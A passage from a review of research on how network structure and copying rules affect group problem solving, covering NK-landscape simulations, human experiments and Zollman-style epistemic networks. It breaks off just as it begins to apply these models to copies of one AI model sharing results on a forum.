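*Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* (Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone, 2022) started with a ring in which each agent had two neighbours, then gradually added contacts. When agents copied whole solutions, the ring's advantage disappeared after only a few more contacts were added. A manager who slightly thins a dense network to preserve variety may therefore see no effect.

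### Looking less often and copying badly

A group can also slow the spread of solutions without changing who is connected to whom. In another set of runs, Lazer and Friedman let agents look at their contacts' solutions in 100%, 50%, 20% or 10% of rounds. Looking more often led to better solutions in the short run but worse ones in the long run, just as an efficient network did.

An agent that looks at its contacts' solutions in 10% of rounds works alone for about nine rounds between looks. If none of its tests succeeds in that time, it has tried about seven of its 20 bits, and if some succeed, it has moved part of the way toward a local optimum. It may then have a better solution than the contact it would have copied nine rounds earlier.

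The network's density still matters even when agents look at each other less often. In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) ran groups on landscapes with N = 20 and K = 5 in which agents copied only in every fifth round. When agents always copied their best contact in those rounds, their final scores still dropped considerably as the network became denser. With enough links, a single round of copying is enough to bring most of the group to the same solution, however long the agents have worked alone before it.

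Lazer and Friedman also made copying unreliable, so an agent sometimes ended up with an altered version of its contact's solution. Most random changes to a good solution make it worse, so these errors usually lower the agent's performance, but they also lead it to solutions the group has not yet tried.

Boroomand and Smaldino studied a related kind of error in more detail. In their model, each bit of an agent's old solution has some chance of surviving when the agent copies, and they varied this chance from 0 to 50%. On problems with K = 10, more error led to better final solutions but longer searches. The line and ring did better when there was little error. When there was a lot, the full network could do better, because the errors preserved variety and the dense links spread good solutions quickly. The sparse groups often ran out of time because the simulations stopped after 200 rounds,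 so this limit explains part of their disadvantage.

### Easier and harder problems

Lazer and Friedman also tried landscapes with K = 0 and K = 1, where slow communication has little or no advantage. At K = 0 the landscape has a single peak, which every network reaches, and efficient networks reach it sooner.

Herrmann, Grahl and Rothlauf (2014), in *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving*, ran the model at every value of K from 0 to 19. For each value, they generated 100 landscapes and ran the line and the full network 100 times on each. They measured success by how often at least one agent found the best solution instead of by the average score, since a company looking for an effective drug, for instance, needs only one member to find it.

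The line did better at intermediate values of K, and the difference shrank towards zero at both ends of the range. At K = 19, a solution's score doesn't help predict the scores of neighbouring solutions, so finding the best one is mostly luck in either network. Herrmann and colleagues found the same hump-shaped pattern with the travelling-salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. They varied the number of cities from 1 to 20, and the choice of network made a difference only for intermediate numbers.

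Campbell and colleagues got a different result for very rugged problems. When agents copied whole solutions, the ring beat the full network at every level of difficulty above the easiest. The studies' different measures probably explain most of the disagreement. Campbell and colleagues averaged the scores of all agents, and a group with no realistic chance of finding the highest peak can still stop on a better or worse one. Whether slow communication is worthwhile on a very hard problem therefore depends on whether the group needs the best answer or just a good one.

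The number of peaks doesn't fully describe how hard a landscape is either. Barkoczi and colleagues ran groups of 100 agents on 15 landscapes with many peaks. Two were NK landscapes, with K = 5 and K = 10, and most of the others were surfaces that engineers use to test search programs. A sparse network with four contacts per agent ended with better solutions than the full network on the NK landscapes and on some of the other surfaces. On others, the full network led early and the sparse one eventually matched it, and on a few the choice of network made little difference.

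One of the 15 was a surface that Mason and Watts had designed for an experiment with people. It has 1,090 peaks on average, almost as many as the landscape with K = 5, which has 1,143, yet the two networks ranked in the opposite order on it. Barkoczi and colleagues could not identify the feature of a landscape that determines which network does better. They suspect that peaks in NK landscapes can be reached from wider areas, which would make patient local climbing unusually productive there. If so, Lazer and Friedman chose a type of problem that favors the line.

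### Scores to the eighth power

Lazer and Friedman did not report plain NK scores. They divided each score by the highest on the landscape and raised the result to the eighth power. On an NK landscape, most solutions have similar scores, and this transformation spreads out the upper end:

| Score as a share of the best | Score after transformation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 |
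| 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.06 |

A group that stops 5% below the best solution thus appears to fall short by a third. Whether this exaggerates the loss depends on the problem. In a market where the best product takes most of the sales, a small difference in quality can be worth a lot, but in many other settings a solution 95% as good as the best would be adequate.

The transformation doesn't affect what the agents do, because they only compare two solutions to see which scores higher, and raising positive numbers to the eighth power leaves their order unchanged. It can, however, change the order of group averages. Suppose every member of one group scores 0.90, while half of another group score 0.97 and half score 0.80. The first group has the higher average before the transformation (0.90 against 0.885), but the second has the higher average after it (0.48 against 0.43).

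The transformation favours a group with a spread of scores, which affects the timing of the crossover. Around round 18, the full network has more or less settled on one solution while the line still holds many, so on plain scores the line would probably take the lead somewhat later. Once each group has agreed on a single solution, its average is that solution's score, so the long-run count of 845 wins to 26 would be the same on either scale. Herrmann and colleagues used a measure that does not depend on the scale, and the line still came out ahead at intermediate K.

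### Short-sighted agents that copy everything

The agents in this model are simple hill climbers without memory. Once they are all on the same peak, they cannot leave it, so avoiding bad peaks depends entirely on the network.

Barkoczi and colleagues relaxed this by replacing 20% of the agents' own tests with jumps to a random place on the landscape, which an agent accepted only if it scored higher there. Groups did far better with jumps than without, and the sparse network's advantage was clearest when agents could not jump.

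Boroomand and Smaldino tried two other improvements. Some agents tested five single-bit changes at a time and took the best one. Others flipped up to five bits at once. Both kinds reached better solutions than ordinary agents on problems with K = 10, and flipping several bits helped more. An agent that can change several bits at once can leave a local optimum, so given unlimited time it will always find the highest peak, even if early agreement delays the search.

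Agents in the model also copy a solution in full or not at all, and this assumption strongly affects the results. Campbell and colleagues replaced it with partial copying, in which an agent copies each bit of a better solution with 50% probability. They used 100 agents, landscapes with N = 15 and runs of 2,500 rounds, and each agent looked at one random contact per round. With full copying, they reproduced Lazer and Friedman's result. With partial copying, both networks reached better solutions, the ring's advantage largely disappeared for K between 4 and 7, and the full network was better for K above 10.

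An agent that copies half of a very different solution ends up with a mix of the two, usually one that no agent has tried. Copying therefore creates new solutions while the group is still diverse. This effect is stronger in a fully connected network, where agents can copy from anyone, because any two agents' solutions tend to differ more than those of neighbours on a ring. Once the solutions have become similar, copying half of one changes only a few bits and helps the group converge. At K = 6 with partial copying, the fully connected group kept more variety in the early rounds than the ring did, which is the reverse of what happens when agents copy everything.

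Performance also depended on how much agents copied. In the full network at K = 6, agents did best when they copied a single bit from a better-scoring contact, and performance declined slightly with each further bit. On the ring, copying a few more bits helped because neighbours' solutions were already similar. However much they copied, agents in both networks could see their contacts' scores and solutions. Most of the harm from fast communication came when agents replaced their entire solution with a better-scoring one.

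## Do human groups behave as the simulations predict?

Unlike Lazer and Friedman's agents, people can ignore a better answer, copy part of it or jump to something nobody has tried, so fast communication might do less harm in a human group. Researchers have tested this by giving groups problems with a known best answer and controlling who could see whose work. Groups that communicated slowly did better than fast ones in some of these experiments and worse in others.

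Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers between 0 and 100. A hidden rule turned each guess into a score, and each member of a group saw the guesses and scores of their neighbours in the network. In line with the simulations, fully connected groups found the best number soonest when the scores had a single peak, but groups did better in a small-world network when there were three peaks.

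In another of their experiments, two peaks were equally high, and the members of a group still tended to end up on the same one. This did not lower their payoffs, but it shows that people give up variety even when the alternative is just as good.

However, guessing a number is a small search problem, since ten people who split up the range could test nearly every whole number in ten rounds.

### Searching a map for oil

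*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) used a larger problem, and its result contradicts the simulations. In 256 web-based experiments, groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional map for oil over 15 rounds. In every round, each player chose a spot, then saw its payoff and the choices and payoffs of their contacts. The map had one main peak, and random noise added many lower ones where a group could get stuck. Mason and Watts designed the map to have the features thought to favour slow communication.

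Every player had exactly three contacts, and only the pattern of links varied between networks. Two players were on average 2.20 steps apart in the most efficient of the eight networks and 3.87 in the least efficient. Groups in the efficient networks earned more. Networked groups also did better on average than people who searched alone, because good finds could spread.

He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalyzed these data, using 232 of the games, from 29 sessions in which a group played once on each network. The average payoff was 4.65 points lower for each additional step of average path length, a difference of nearly 8 points between the networks with the shortest and longest average paths. If path length made no difference, a slope at least this steep would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p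 = 0.010). When they averaged all the games on each network, leaving eight data points, the slope stayed the same but p rose to 0.082, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The second calculation matters because Mason and Watts ran their 232 games on only eight networks. If one network suited the task for some reason other than its path length, all 29 games on it would share that advantage, and running more games on it would not remove the problem. From the standard error that He and colleagues give for the eight-network slope, the 95% range runs from a loss of about 10 points per step to a gain of just under 1. Efficient networks still appear to do better on this task, but the evidence is weaker than one would expect from 232 games. The players in He and colleagues' own games were language models and other programs, so the paper adds no new human data.

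### How the players copied

Mason and Watts attributed their result to how individuals decide when to copy. In He and colleagues' summary of this explanation, people copied their neighbours only partly and with errors, so the group kept enough variety for fast communication to remain an advantage. Partial copying had a similar effect in Campbell and colleagues' simulations.

The players' moves give this some support. He and colleagues counted a guess as copied if it fell within three grid units of a neighbour's guess from the previous round. By that measure, players copied 54% of the time. The average distance between two players' guesses fell from 43 units to 10 over the game, so groups converged, but not everyone ended on the same spot.

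But the measure cannot distinguish copying from staying put. A player who stays on a good peak beside a neighbour counts as copying in every round, even if that player found the peak first. This makes the strong correlation (0.69) between how often individuals copied and how much they earned hard to interpret. Copying may have raised earnings, or several players may have moved to the same good spots and stayed there.

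Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) suggest another reading in *Facts and Figuring*. They point out that Mason and Watts's players explored more in efficient networks than in inefficient ones, whereas Lazer and Friedman's agents explored less. They think the property that matters is clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also connected to each other. Players in a tight cluster may see two or three contacts on the same spot, which makes it look like a safe choice.

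Lazer and Friedman's line network has no clustering and their fully connected network has the maximum, so on this reading both studies found that clustering reduces exploration. But Mason and Watts's eight networks rank in much the same order by clustering as by path length, as He and colleagues note, so we can't tell from the oil-map data which of the two affected exploration.

The map may explain the result better than any human habit does, because Barkoczi and colleagues' simulated agents also did better in the full network than in the sparse one when searching maps of this kind.

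### A competition under the model's rules

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, found the opposite in an experiment that followed Lazer and Friedman's rules closely. They asked 180 people with some training in statistics to build models that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales. Participants chose which of 11 or 14 variables to include. The score rewarded accuracy and penalized variables that added little.

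Brackbill and Centola altered the data so that some variables improved a model only if a second variable was also included, much as activities A, B and C had to be adopted together. They then scored every possible model and found between 9 and 16 local optima per problem. In the sales problem, 16 of the 16,384 possible models were local optima, or one in 1,024. The proportion on Lazer and Friedman's landscapes was similar, at about one in 900.

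In each of eight trials, two groups worked on the same problem from the same set of starting models. Seven trials had groups of 10 and one had groups of 20. Everyone in the efficient group was linked to everyone else, while members of the inefficient group formed a ring and saw the work of their four nearest neighbours. The efficient group's screens showed only the four best solutions, so that people in both groups had the same amount to read. Each trial lasted 15 one-minute rounds.

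After the first round, the average solution in the efficient groups was 69% better than in the inefficient ones, because most members had copied the best model available. By the last round, the inefficient group had a better average solution and a better top solution in all eight trials. Its top solution was 20% better on average. Inefficient groups found the best possible model in four trials, and efficient groups never found it. If the networks were equally good, one of them would win all eight trials less than 1% of the time.

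This happened because the inefficient groups discovered 36% more distinct solutions, even though members of both kinds of group explored equally often. In the efficient groups, many people tested changes to the same model and so repeated one another's work, as Lazer and Friedman's agents do in a full network.

Eight wins out of eight is strong evidence about these two networks, but the trials used only three data sets. Five of the trials used the sales data with the columns in a different order, which leaves the landscape unchanged. All four trials in which a group found the best possible model were among those five.

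### Why the ring won here

Much of the difference from the oil map comes from what the software allowed. Participants could add or remove one variable per round, and if the score fell, the software restored their previous model. They could copy a neighbour's model only if it scored higher, and the copy replaced their own model entirely. Nobody could combine parts of two models or accept a temporary loss to reach a better one. On Mason and Watts's map, by contrast, a player could move to any spot in a single round.

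Brackbill and Centola chose these rules to study settings where people face strong pressure to improve at every step. They argue that earlier experiments had conflicting results because each relaxed some part of Lazer and Friedman's model. Their experiment shows that the mechanism works in human groups that have to follow the model's rules, but it can't show how often people would search that way if given a choice.

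Participants still decided for themselves whether to copy. In the first round of a fully connected group of ten, nine simulated agents would have copied the leader. Only 64% of the people in the efficient groups did, and those groups still ended up behind. So copying can do harm even when it is less automatic than in the simulation. In additional simulations, Brackbill and Centola let agents sometimes move at random to worse solutions, and the effect of the network stayed much the same. This counts somewhat against the idea that human error alone kept the efficient networks from falling behind on the oil map.

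The two experiments also measured performance differently. Mason and Watts's players earned money from every guess, so a group that improved early kept the benefit even if another group caught up. Brackbill and Centola paid for the final solution and judged the groups on it. As Lazer and Friedman's model predicts, an efficient network looks better when groups are judged on total earnings than when they are judged on the final solution.

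### Inventions that build on each other

The oil map is also unusual in that every spot is open from the start, so one lucky guess can free a group from a poor peak. Technology often doesn't work this way, because people can't invent some things until they have invented others. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, use this contrast to explain why their result differs from Mason and Watts's.

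Derex and Boyd built this dependence into a game. Groups of six had 72 trials to develop a virtual remedy for a virus by mixing ingredients in threes. Two of the 56 possible mixtures unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and mixtures with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. A group needed both A3 and B3 to go further.

In fully connected groups, each member saw the other five members' remedies after each trial. Partially connected groups were split into three pairs. Partners always saw each other's work, but pairs learned from other pairs only through occasional visits by single members, which began halfway through the game.

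| | Fully connected groups | Partially connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 92% |
| Discovered B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Discovered both | 0% | 58% |

Every group that discovered both went on to combine them. The fully connected groups led at first, but they produced their best remedies after only 35 trials on average and did not develop alternatives after that. Players in general adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery in almost 70% of cases, so a fully connected group soon settled on one path. From then on, an early ingredient from the other path would have scored worse than what the group already had.

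Splitting a group into pairs didn't guarantee that the pairs would take different paths. Five of the 12 partially connected groups failed to discover both ingredients, and in three of those five, all three pairs had taken the same path. If each pair chose independently between two equally likely paths, all three would agree a quarter of the time, so chance alone would produce about three such groups out of 12.

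Derex and Boyd designed a game that a group can win only by combining two lines of work, which favours any arrangement that preserves both. The partially connected groups also benefited from both working apart early and meeting later. If their pairs had never met, the groups would have kept their variety, but a pair that had followed only one line could not have combined the two. Derex and Boyd expect some intermediate level of connection to be best outside the laboratory, because small isolated groups also lose skills and invent more slowly.

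### Sharing facts and sharing answers

In the experiments described so far, people shared solutions and their scores. Shore and colleagues separated the search for facts from the search for answers, and found that clustering had opposite effects on the two. They ran 51 sessions in which groups of 16 people had 25 minutes to work out who would carry out a terrorist attack, on what target, where and when. Participants could search a database of 69 to 83 clues once a minute, pass clues to their contacts, enter theories and look at their contacts' theories. Each question took 2 to 10 clues to answer.

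Participants earned money for every minute they had a correct answer entered, but they didn't learn during the session whether an answer was correct. They therefore couldn't copy their most successful contact, as Lazer and Friedman's agents do, and could copy only answers that looked plausible or popular.

Shore and colleagues compared four networks. The "caveman" network had four tight groups of four people with a few links between them, and the hierarchy arranged similar groups around a centre. The rewired network replaced some of the caveman network's local links with shortcuts, and in the ring everyone had two contacts. The last three columns give estimates from their statistical models for groups playing for the first time with one of the three sets of clues.

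| Network | Average path length | Clustering (0 to 1) | Searches per distinct fact | Distinct theories | Group pay per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveman | 2.47 | 0.67 | 4.0 | 35 | $3.92 |
| Hierarchy | 2.81 | 0.73 | 4.1 | 36 | $3.66 |
| Rewired | 1.99 | 0.30 | 4.2 | 41 | $3.56 |
| Ring | 4.00 | 0 | 4.8 | 41 | $3.26 |

People in the caveman network duplicated less of one another's searching than people in the rewired network or the ring. Members of a tight cluster know what the others have found, so they can look for something else. But the two clustered networks produced fewer distinct theories. Among people who copied a theory, those in clustered positions were more likely to copy a wrong one.

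On this task, the gain in facts outweighed the loss of theories, and the caveman groups earned significantly more than the rewired and ring groups. A group that had gathered the right clues could usually work out the answer, so it had less need for a wide range of theories. Shore and colleagues say that variety of theories could matter much more on other problems, and that researchers should test more rugged ones.

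Path length does not predict the ranking, since the network with the shortest paths came third and the one with the longest came last. The ring also gave people fewer contacts than the other networks, which may partly explain its poor result, so the lack of clustering may not be the only cause. The comparison between the caveman and rewired networks is better evidence of clustering's effect, because members of both had about three and a half contacts on average.

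### No general rule about communication

These experiments don't support a general rule that groups do better when they communicate less. Mason and Watts's groups earned more when information spread faster, and Shore and colleagues' groups earned the least in the network with the longest paths. Arranging staff in a ring because of Brackbill and Centola's result would probably make their work worse on a task like Shore and colleagues'.

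The evidence against connecting everyone to everyone in a full network is stronger. Brackbill and Centola tested a full network, as did Derex and Boyd, and in both experiments it led early but finished behind. Mason and Watts compared eight sparse networks with one another, so their result doesn't show that a full network would have beaten all of them. The 20-person ring that Brackbill and Centola call inefficient has an average path length of 2.89, which is in the middle of the range that Mason and Watts tested. Some intermediate amount of communication might be best on both tasks, although these experiments don't test that directly.

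Simulations can reproduce either result. Barkoczi and Galesic did so by changing how agents choose whom to copy, and Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025) did so in *Copy or collaborate?* by changing what agents communicate. Either factor could explain the human results, but the experiments differ from one another in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause.

The experiments were also small and short, with no more than 20 members in any group and most tasks taking less than half an hour. In a research group that works for months, members have time to notice that everyone has settled on one idea and to try something else. A popular approach also has time to shape what everybody reads and whom the group hires, which none of these experiments could capture.

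## When does fast sharing help, and when does it harm?

To learn why fast communication helps some groups and hurts others, researchers have changed one feature of a simulation at a time. They have varied how members choose what to copy, what they tell one another, which landscape they search and how far they can trust a result. Each of these can weaken the effect of the network, and some can reverse it.

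### Whom members copy

Lazer and Friedman's agents always copied their most successful contact. Barkoczi and Galesic compared this rule, best-member copying, with conformity copying, in which an agent adopts the solution most common among the contacts it looks at. They ran groups of 100 agents for 200 rounds on landscapes with N = 15 and K = 7, and averaged the results of 1,000 runs for each setting.

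In every round, an agent applies its rule to a random sample of three or nine of its contacts. It adopts the solution it picks only if that solution scores higher than its own, so even a conforming agent never gives up a better solution to join a majority. If the solution doesn't score higher, or if all the solutions in the sample are equally common, the agent tests a one-bit change, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did.

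Inefficient networks ended with better solutions under best-member copying, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations, but efficient networks ended with better solutions under conformity copying. The correlation between a network's longest path and its final score was 0.83 under best-member copying and −0.77 under conformity copying. Best-member copying gave better results early on. In the long run, conformity copying with samples of three beat best-member copying in every network, and samples of three did better than samples of nine under both rules.

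A small calculation suggests why. Suppose that one in ten of an agent's many contacts has found the same good solution, and the rest all hold different, worse ones. The chance that the agent picks out the good solution in one round is:

| Rule | Sample of three | Sample of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Best-member copying | 27% | 61% |
| Conformity copying | 3% | 23% |

A solution that only one agent holds can't spread by conformity, because it never appears twice in a sample. The 100 random starting solutions come from 32,768 possible ones and are nearly always all different, so agents in a conformity group begin by searching alone. They start copying only after several of them have reached the same solution, and by then most have explored their own part of the landscape.

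Slow copying explains only part of the small-sample conformity group's advantage. Agents that never copied explored the most, yet they ended with worse solutions than that group. The group's success also depended on spreading a good solution once several members had reached it.

This need probably explains why efficient networks do better under conformity. The copying rule already preserves variety, so the remaining difficulty is spreading good solutions to everyone. In a sparse network with tight clusters, neighbours who have copied one another all hold the same locally popular solution, and a better one from elsewhere seldom appears twice in a sample. In an efficient network, a sample is closer to a random draw from the whole group.

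Barkoczi and Galesic concluded from simulations that groups do best when either the network or the copying rule promotes exploration and the other promotes exploitation. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a synthesis of network research, repeats this as a general lesson but cites only those simulations as evidence.

They also suggest that conformity could explain why Mason and Watts's players did better in efficient networks. Those players were disproportionately likely to copy a spot if two or three of their contacts were already on it. But a spot that attracts several contacts usually has a high payoff too, so the players may have been responding to the payoff rather than to the number of contacts there.

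### What members tell each other

In most of these models, members pass on finished solutions and their scores. *Copy or collaborate?* adds the advice that colleagues also give each other. Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson placed 16 agents on maps of 100 by 100 cells, generated in the same way as Mason and Watts's oil map. Every agent and every cell has one of 100 skill types. An agent can see the scores of the eight cells around it and of any cell of its own type up to six units away, and it moves to the best cell it can see.

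An agent that copies also considers the cells its contacts occupy, and moves to the best of them if that cell scores higher than any other it can see. An agent that collaborates stays in its own part of the map and learns the scores of the nearby cells that its contacts, given their skills, would try from its position.

On maps with many peaks, groups that only copied found worse top solutions than 16 agents who never communicated. Copying did raise the group's average, because every member ended up with the best solution the group found. Groups that only collaborated found better top solutions than the independent agents, but their weaker members did not catch up.

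The line network beat the full network when agents only copied, but when they only collaborated, the full network had a better top solution and a better average. The results were similar on NK landscapes.

This kind of collaboration depends on agents having different skills. An agent can see its eight immediate neighbours. Another 104 cells lie within six units, and on average about one of them matches any given skill, so an agent on its own sees about 9 cells. With two contacts in the line it sees about 11, and with 15 contacts in the full network about 23. If all 16 agents had the same skill, an agent would still see only those 9 cells, however many contacts it asked.

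The count also shows that the model favors collaboration. Advice comes with its true score, so an agent in the full network gets more than twice as much information per move as one working alone, without having to test the advice as it would in practice. When Akçakır and colleagues limited how many contacts an agent could consult at a time, dense networks gained less from collaboration, but the reversal remained.

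They then tried to get both benefits by having groups collaborate for some of ten rounds and copy for the rest. With even one round of collaboration first, the full network beat the line on both the best and the average score. In a full network, a single round of copying at the end is enough to spread the best solution, because every member can see it. In the line, groups that collaborated for too long had too few rounds left to spread what they had found. Copying is much less harmful once members have taken their own searches as far as they can, and a fast network then helps.

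Differing skills can also matter when agents only copy. Baumann, Czaplicka and Rahwan (2024, *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning*) simulated groups of 1,000 agents using best-member copying on landscapes with N = 15 and K = 7. In the diverse groups, agents belonged to 20 classes that each scored the same solutions differently, much as a proposal that suits a mathematician may be of little use to a linguist.

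Groups of identical agents reached a higher average score than diverse groups when agents had four contacts on average, but a lower one when they had 40. This is probably because agents learn mainly from others in their own class. In a diverse group, an agent with 40 contacts has about two in its class, so a dense network works like a sparse one. An agent with four contacts has 0.2 on average, so most agents have nobody useful to copy. Diversity here slows the spread of solutions, and agents do not combine skills. Baumann and colleagues also found that the network affected the best member's score much less than the average score.

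A group's performance also depends on where its differing members are placed in the network. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that groups did best when agents with different abilities were neighbours. But groups did better in the long run when agents with similar knowledge were neighbours, because this kept more variety in the group overall.

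### Which landscape the group searches

Barkoczi and colleagues suggested that the results may also conflict because the two research traditions studied different problems. Organization researchers had mostly used NK landscapes, while behavioural scientists had mostly used simple curves and maps. The team's own mixed results on 15 landscapes are consistent with this.

Even among the maps, the number of peaks poorly predicts the outcome. The sparse network did better on maps with 4,489 and 87,737 peaks, while the choice of network made little difference on maps with 64 and 50,861. Landscapes with more peaks tended to give lower scores in both networks, but the number of peaks accounted for only about 30% of the variation in scores.

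How well agents search alone may be a better guide. Agents that jumped to random places did better than agents that climbed step by step on all 13 maps, but the climbers did better on both NK landscapes. An agent that copies others therefore gives up a valuable climb on an NK landscape, but loses little on a map where most climbs soon end on a low peak. This can't be the whole explanation, since the sparse network also did better on some of the maps.

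The explanation is weaker than it first appears for Mason and Watts's oil map, because studies using that map disagree. Barkoczi and colleagues found that the full network led early and the sparse network caught up but did not overtake it. Barkoczi and Galesic, who also tried the map, and Akçakır and colleagues, who used it for their main results, found that inefficient networks did better when agents copied their best contact.

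A difference in scale may be responsible. Barkoczi and colleagues enlarged the map to 1,001 units on each side, let agents climb one unit at a time and stopped after 100 rounds. A climb of ten steps on the original map would take about a hundred on theirs. Many agents may therefore still have been climbing when the run ended, which would favour fast communication.

The simulations at different values of K showed that the landscape still matters, but the way players copied probably explains at least as much of Mason and Watts's result.

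### When results mislead

Scores are exact in all the models so far in this section, but in much of research they are noisy, and a good method can fail several times in a row. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to study how this affects a group of scientists.

Scientists choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each uses the treatment that looks better to them, then revises their belief using their own results and those of their contacts. Using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one, so if the new treatment is better but everyone gives it up, the group can never discover its mistake.

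The scientists update by Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in odds. A belief of 0.66 that the new treatment is better corresponds to odds of 0.66/0.34, or about 1.94. After each result,

new odds = old odds × P(result if the new treatment is better) / P(result if it is worse)

In Zollman's example, four researchers start with different estimates of the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one: 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it is probably better, so only they try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds.

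| Researcher | Belief at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share their results, all four fall below 0.5, and they abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they don't share, D is still above 0.5 and tries again, so the group may still correct the error.

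None of the four has made a mistake in reasoning, and seeing both results gives a better basis for judgement than seeing one. But sharing causes trouble because the same evidence also determines what all four do next.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten scientists, with random starting beliefs and 10,000 runs per network. The networks were a ring, a wheel (a ring with one member linked to everyone) and a full network. The ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the full network. The order was reversed for speed. Among all possible networks of six scientists, density predicted reliability better than any other common measure, and sparser networks were more reliable.

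He also compared the full six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many people in the full network changed treatment. When only one person was still using the new treatment, the full network was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round.

Fast sharing can lead a group to settle on the worse treatment only when the new treatment is better. If the old one is better, every group eventually settles on it, because anyone who tries the new one keeps producing evidence against it. In that case, limiting communication only delays agreement.

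In a second version from 2010, Zollman let scientists consider any possible success rate for each method, and sparse networks were again more reliable. Members with strong initial opinions could also protect a group, since a few bad results didn't change their minds. But groups with both strong opinions and a sparse network often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, so Zollman concluded that diversity is useful only for a time.

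### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman set the success rates at 0.5 for the old method and 0.501 for the new one, and each scientist tried their chosen method 1,000 times per round. He reported that the ranking of the networks did not depend on such choices. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested this by running the 2007 model over a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each.

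With ten scientists, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The arithmetic of luck explains why. The table gives the chance that 1,000 trials of the better method produce more failures than successes:

| Success rate of the better method | Chance of a misleading batch | Advantage of the ring over the full network |
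|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | Clear |
| 0.51 | 25% | Under 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | None |

A batch of 1,000 trials gives the right answer only slightly more often than a coin toss would at 0.501, but it is usually right at 0.525. Several batches combined are almost always right at 0.525.

Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage, because scientists then reacted more often to short runs of bad luck. Larger groups reduced the advantage. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the full network settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. The full network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. Few research groups would accept that delay to avoid an error that occurs in less than 1% of runs.

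Rosenstock and colleagues never found the full network to be more reliable in this model. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, eight agents sometimes try the method that looks worse. The ring earned a higher average payoff when they did this in 5% of rounds, but the full network earned more at 35%, because the group no longer depended on the network to keep both methods under test. Both differences shrank as the better method became easier to recognize.

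In other simulations, too, the danger is confined to difficult problems. In *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), groups settled on the wrong answer only in the fully connected network and only on the harder problems, and even then rarely. Zollman (2025), surveying the field, finds no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

Rosenstock and colleagues also question the remedy. The ring helps when evidence is scarce, but it is odd to withhold evidence from colleagues when they have so little. A group could instead require more data before it drops a method, or keep some members working on the one that looks worse. Either would guard against unlucky results without slowing the sharing of evidence.

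### Transient diversity

Sparse networks, conformity copying and strong opinions all delay agreement. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues (2023) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that this delay is why they help groups solve problems. They claim that anything that extends transient diversity will improve the solution a group finally agrees on, but the group will take longer to reach it.

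Models from several fields, including NK landscapes, March's model of organizational learning and Zollman's model of scientists, suggest that groups can find better solutions when their members explore different approaches for longer. Some of the mechanisms that keep this diversity going would look like faults in a team. Members who switch only for a much better solution stay with their own line of work for longer. Slight distrust between two groups has a similar effect, although strong distrust can leave them permanently divided. Conformity, in the sense of copying what most members do, can also help. But in a model where members felt social pressure to agree, groups were less likely to agree on a good solution.

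The principle explains the reversals described above. Fast networks did well where something else preserved variety, such as a cautious copying rule, advice that left agents in their own part of the map, or members who kept testing the less promising method. Smaldino and colleagues note the same pattern and warn that the benefits of different mechanisms may not add up. A team that already has stubborn members could do worse if it also removed links from its network.

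The principle is less helpful as a guide to action because it doesn't specify how long diversity should last. It also covers only problems that have clear scores and are too hard for one member to solve alone, and only teams whose members share the same goal.

Even within those limits, there is at least one exception. When members of March's organization start with the same bias, slow learning preserves variety for longer but leaves the organization knowing less, because variety is useful only if some of the preserved beliefs are right. Collaboration doesn't fully fit the pattern either, because part of its benefit comes from the extra information that agents receive with each move.

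The table shows how fast sharing affects the quality of a group's final solution in the models. In most of them, fast sharing also leads the group to agree sooner.

| Condition | Fast sharing helps or does no harm | Fast sharing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | Members adopt what several contacts already use, if it beats their own | Members adopt their best contact's whole solution |
| What members share | Advice from contacts with different skills, with copying left until later | Finished solutions, from the start |
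| Landscape | A single peak | Many peaks, where patient climbing would pay off |
| Reliability of results | Large differences between methods, large batches or many members | Small differences, small batches and few members |
| Members' own experiments | Frequent, including on options that look worse | Rare |

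## What do the models predict for copies of one AI model that share at once?

Copies of one AI model that post everything to a shared forum are at the extreme of nearly every factor these simulations vary. The copies all start with the same knowledge, and each can read a result as soon as it appears and reuse another copy's work without error.

| Setting | In the simulations | Copies with a shared forum |
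|---|---|---|
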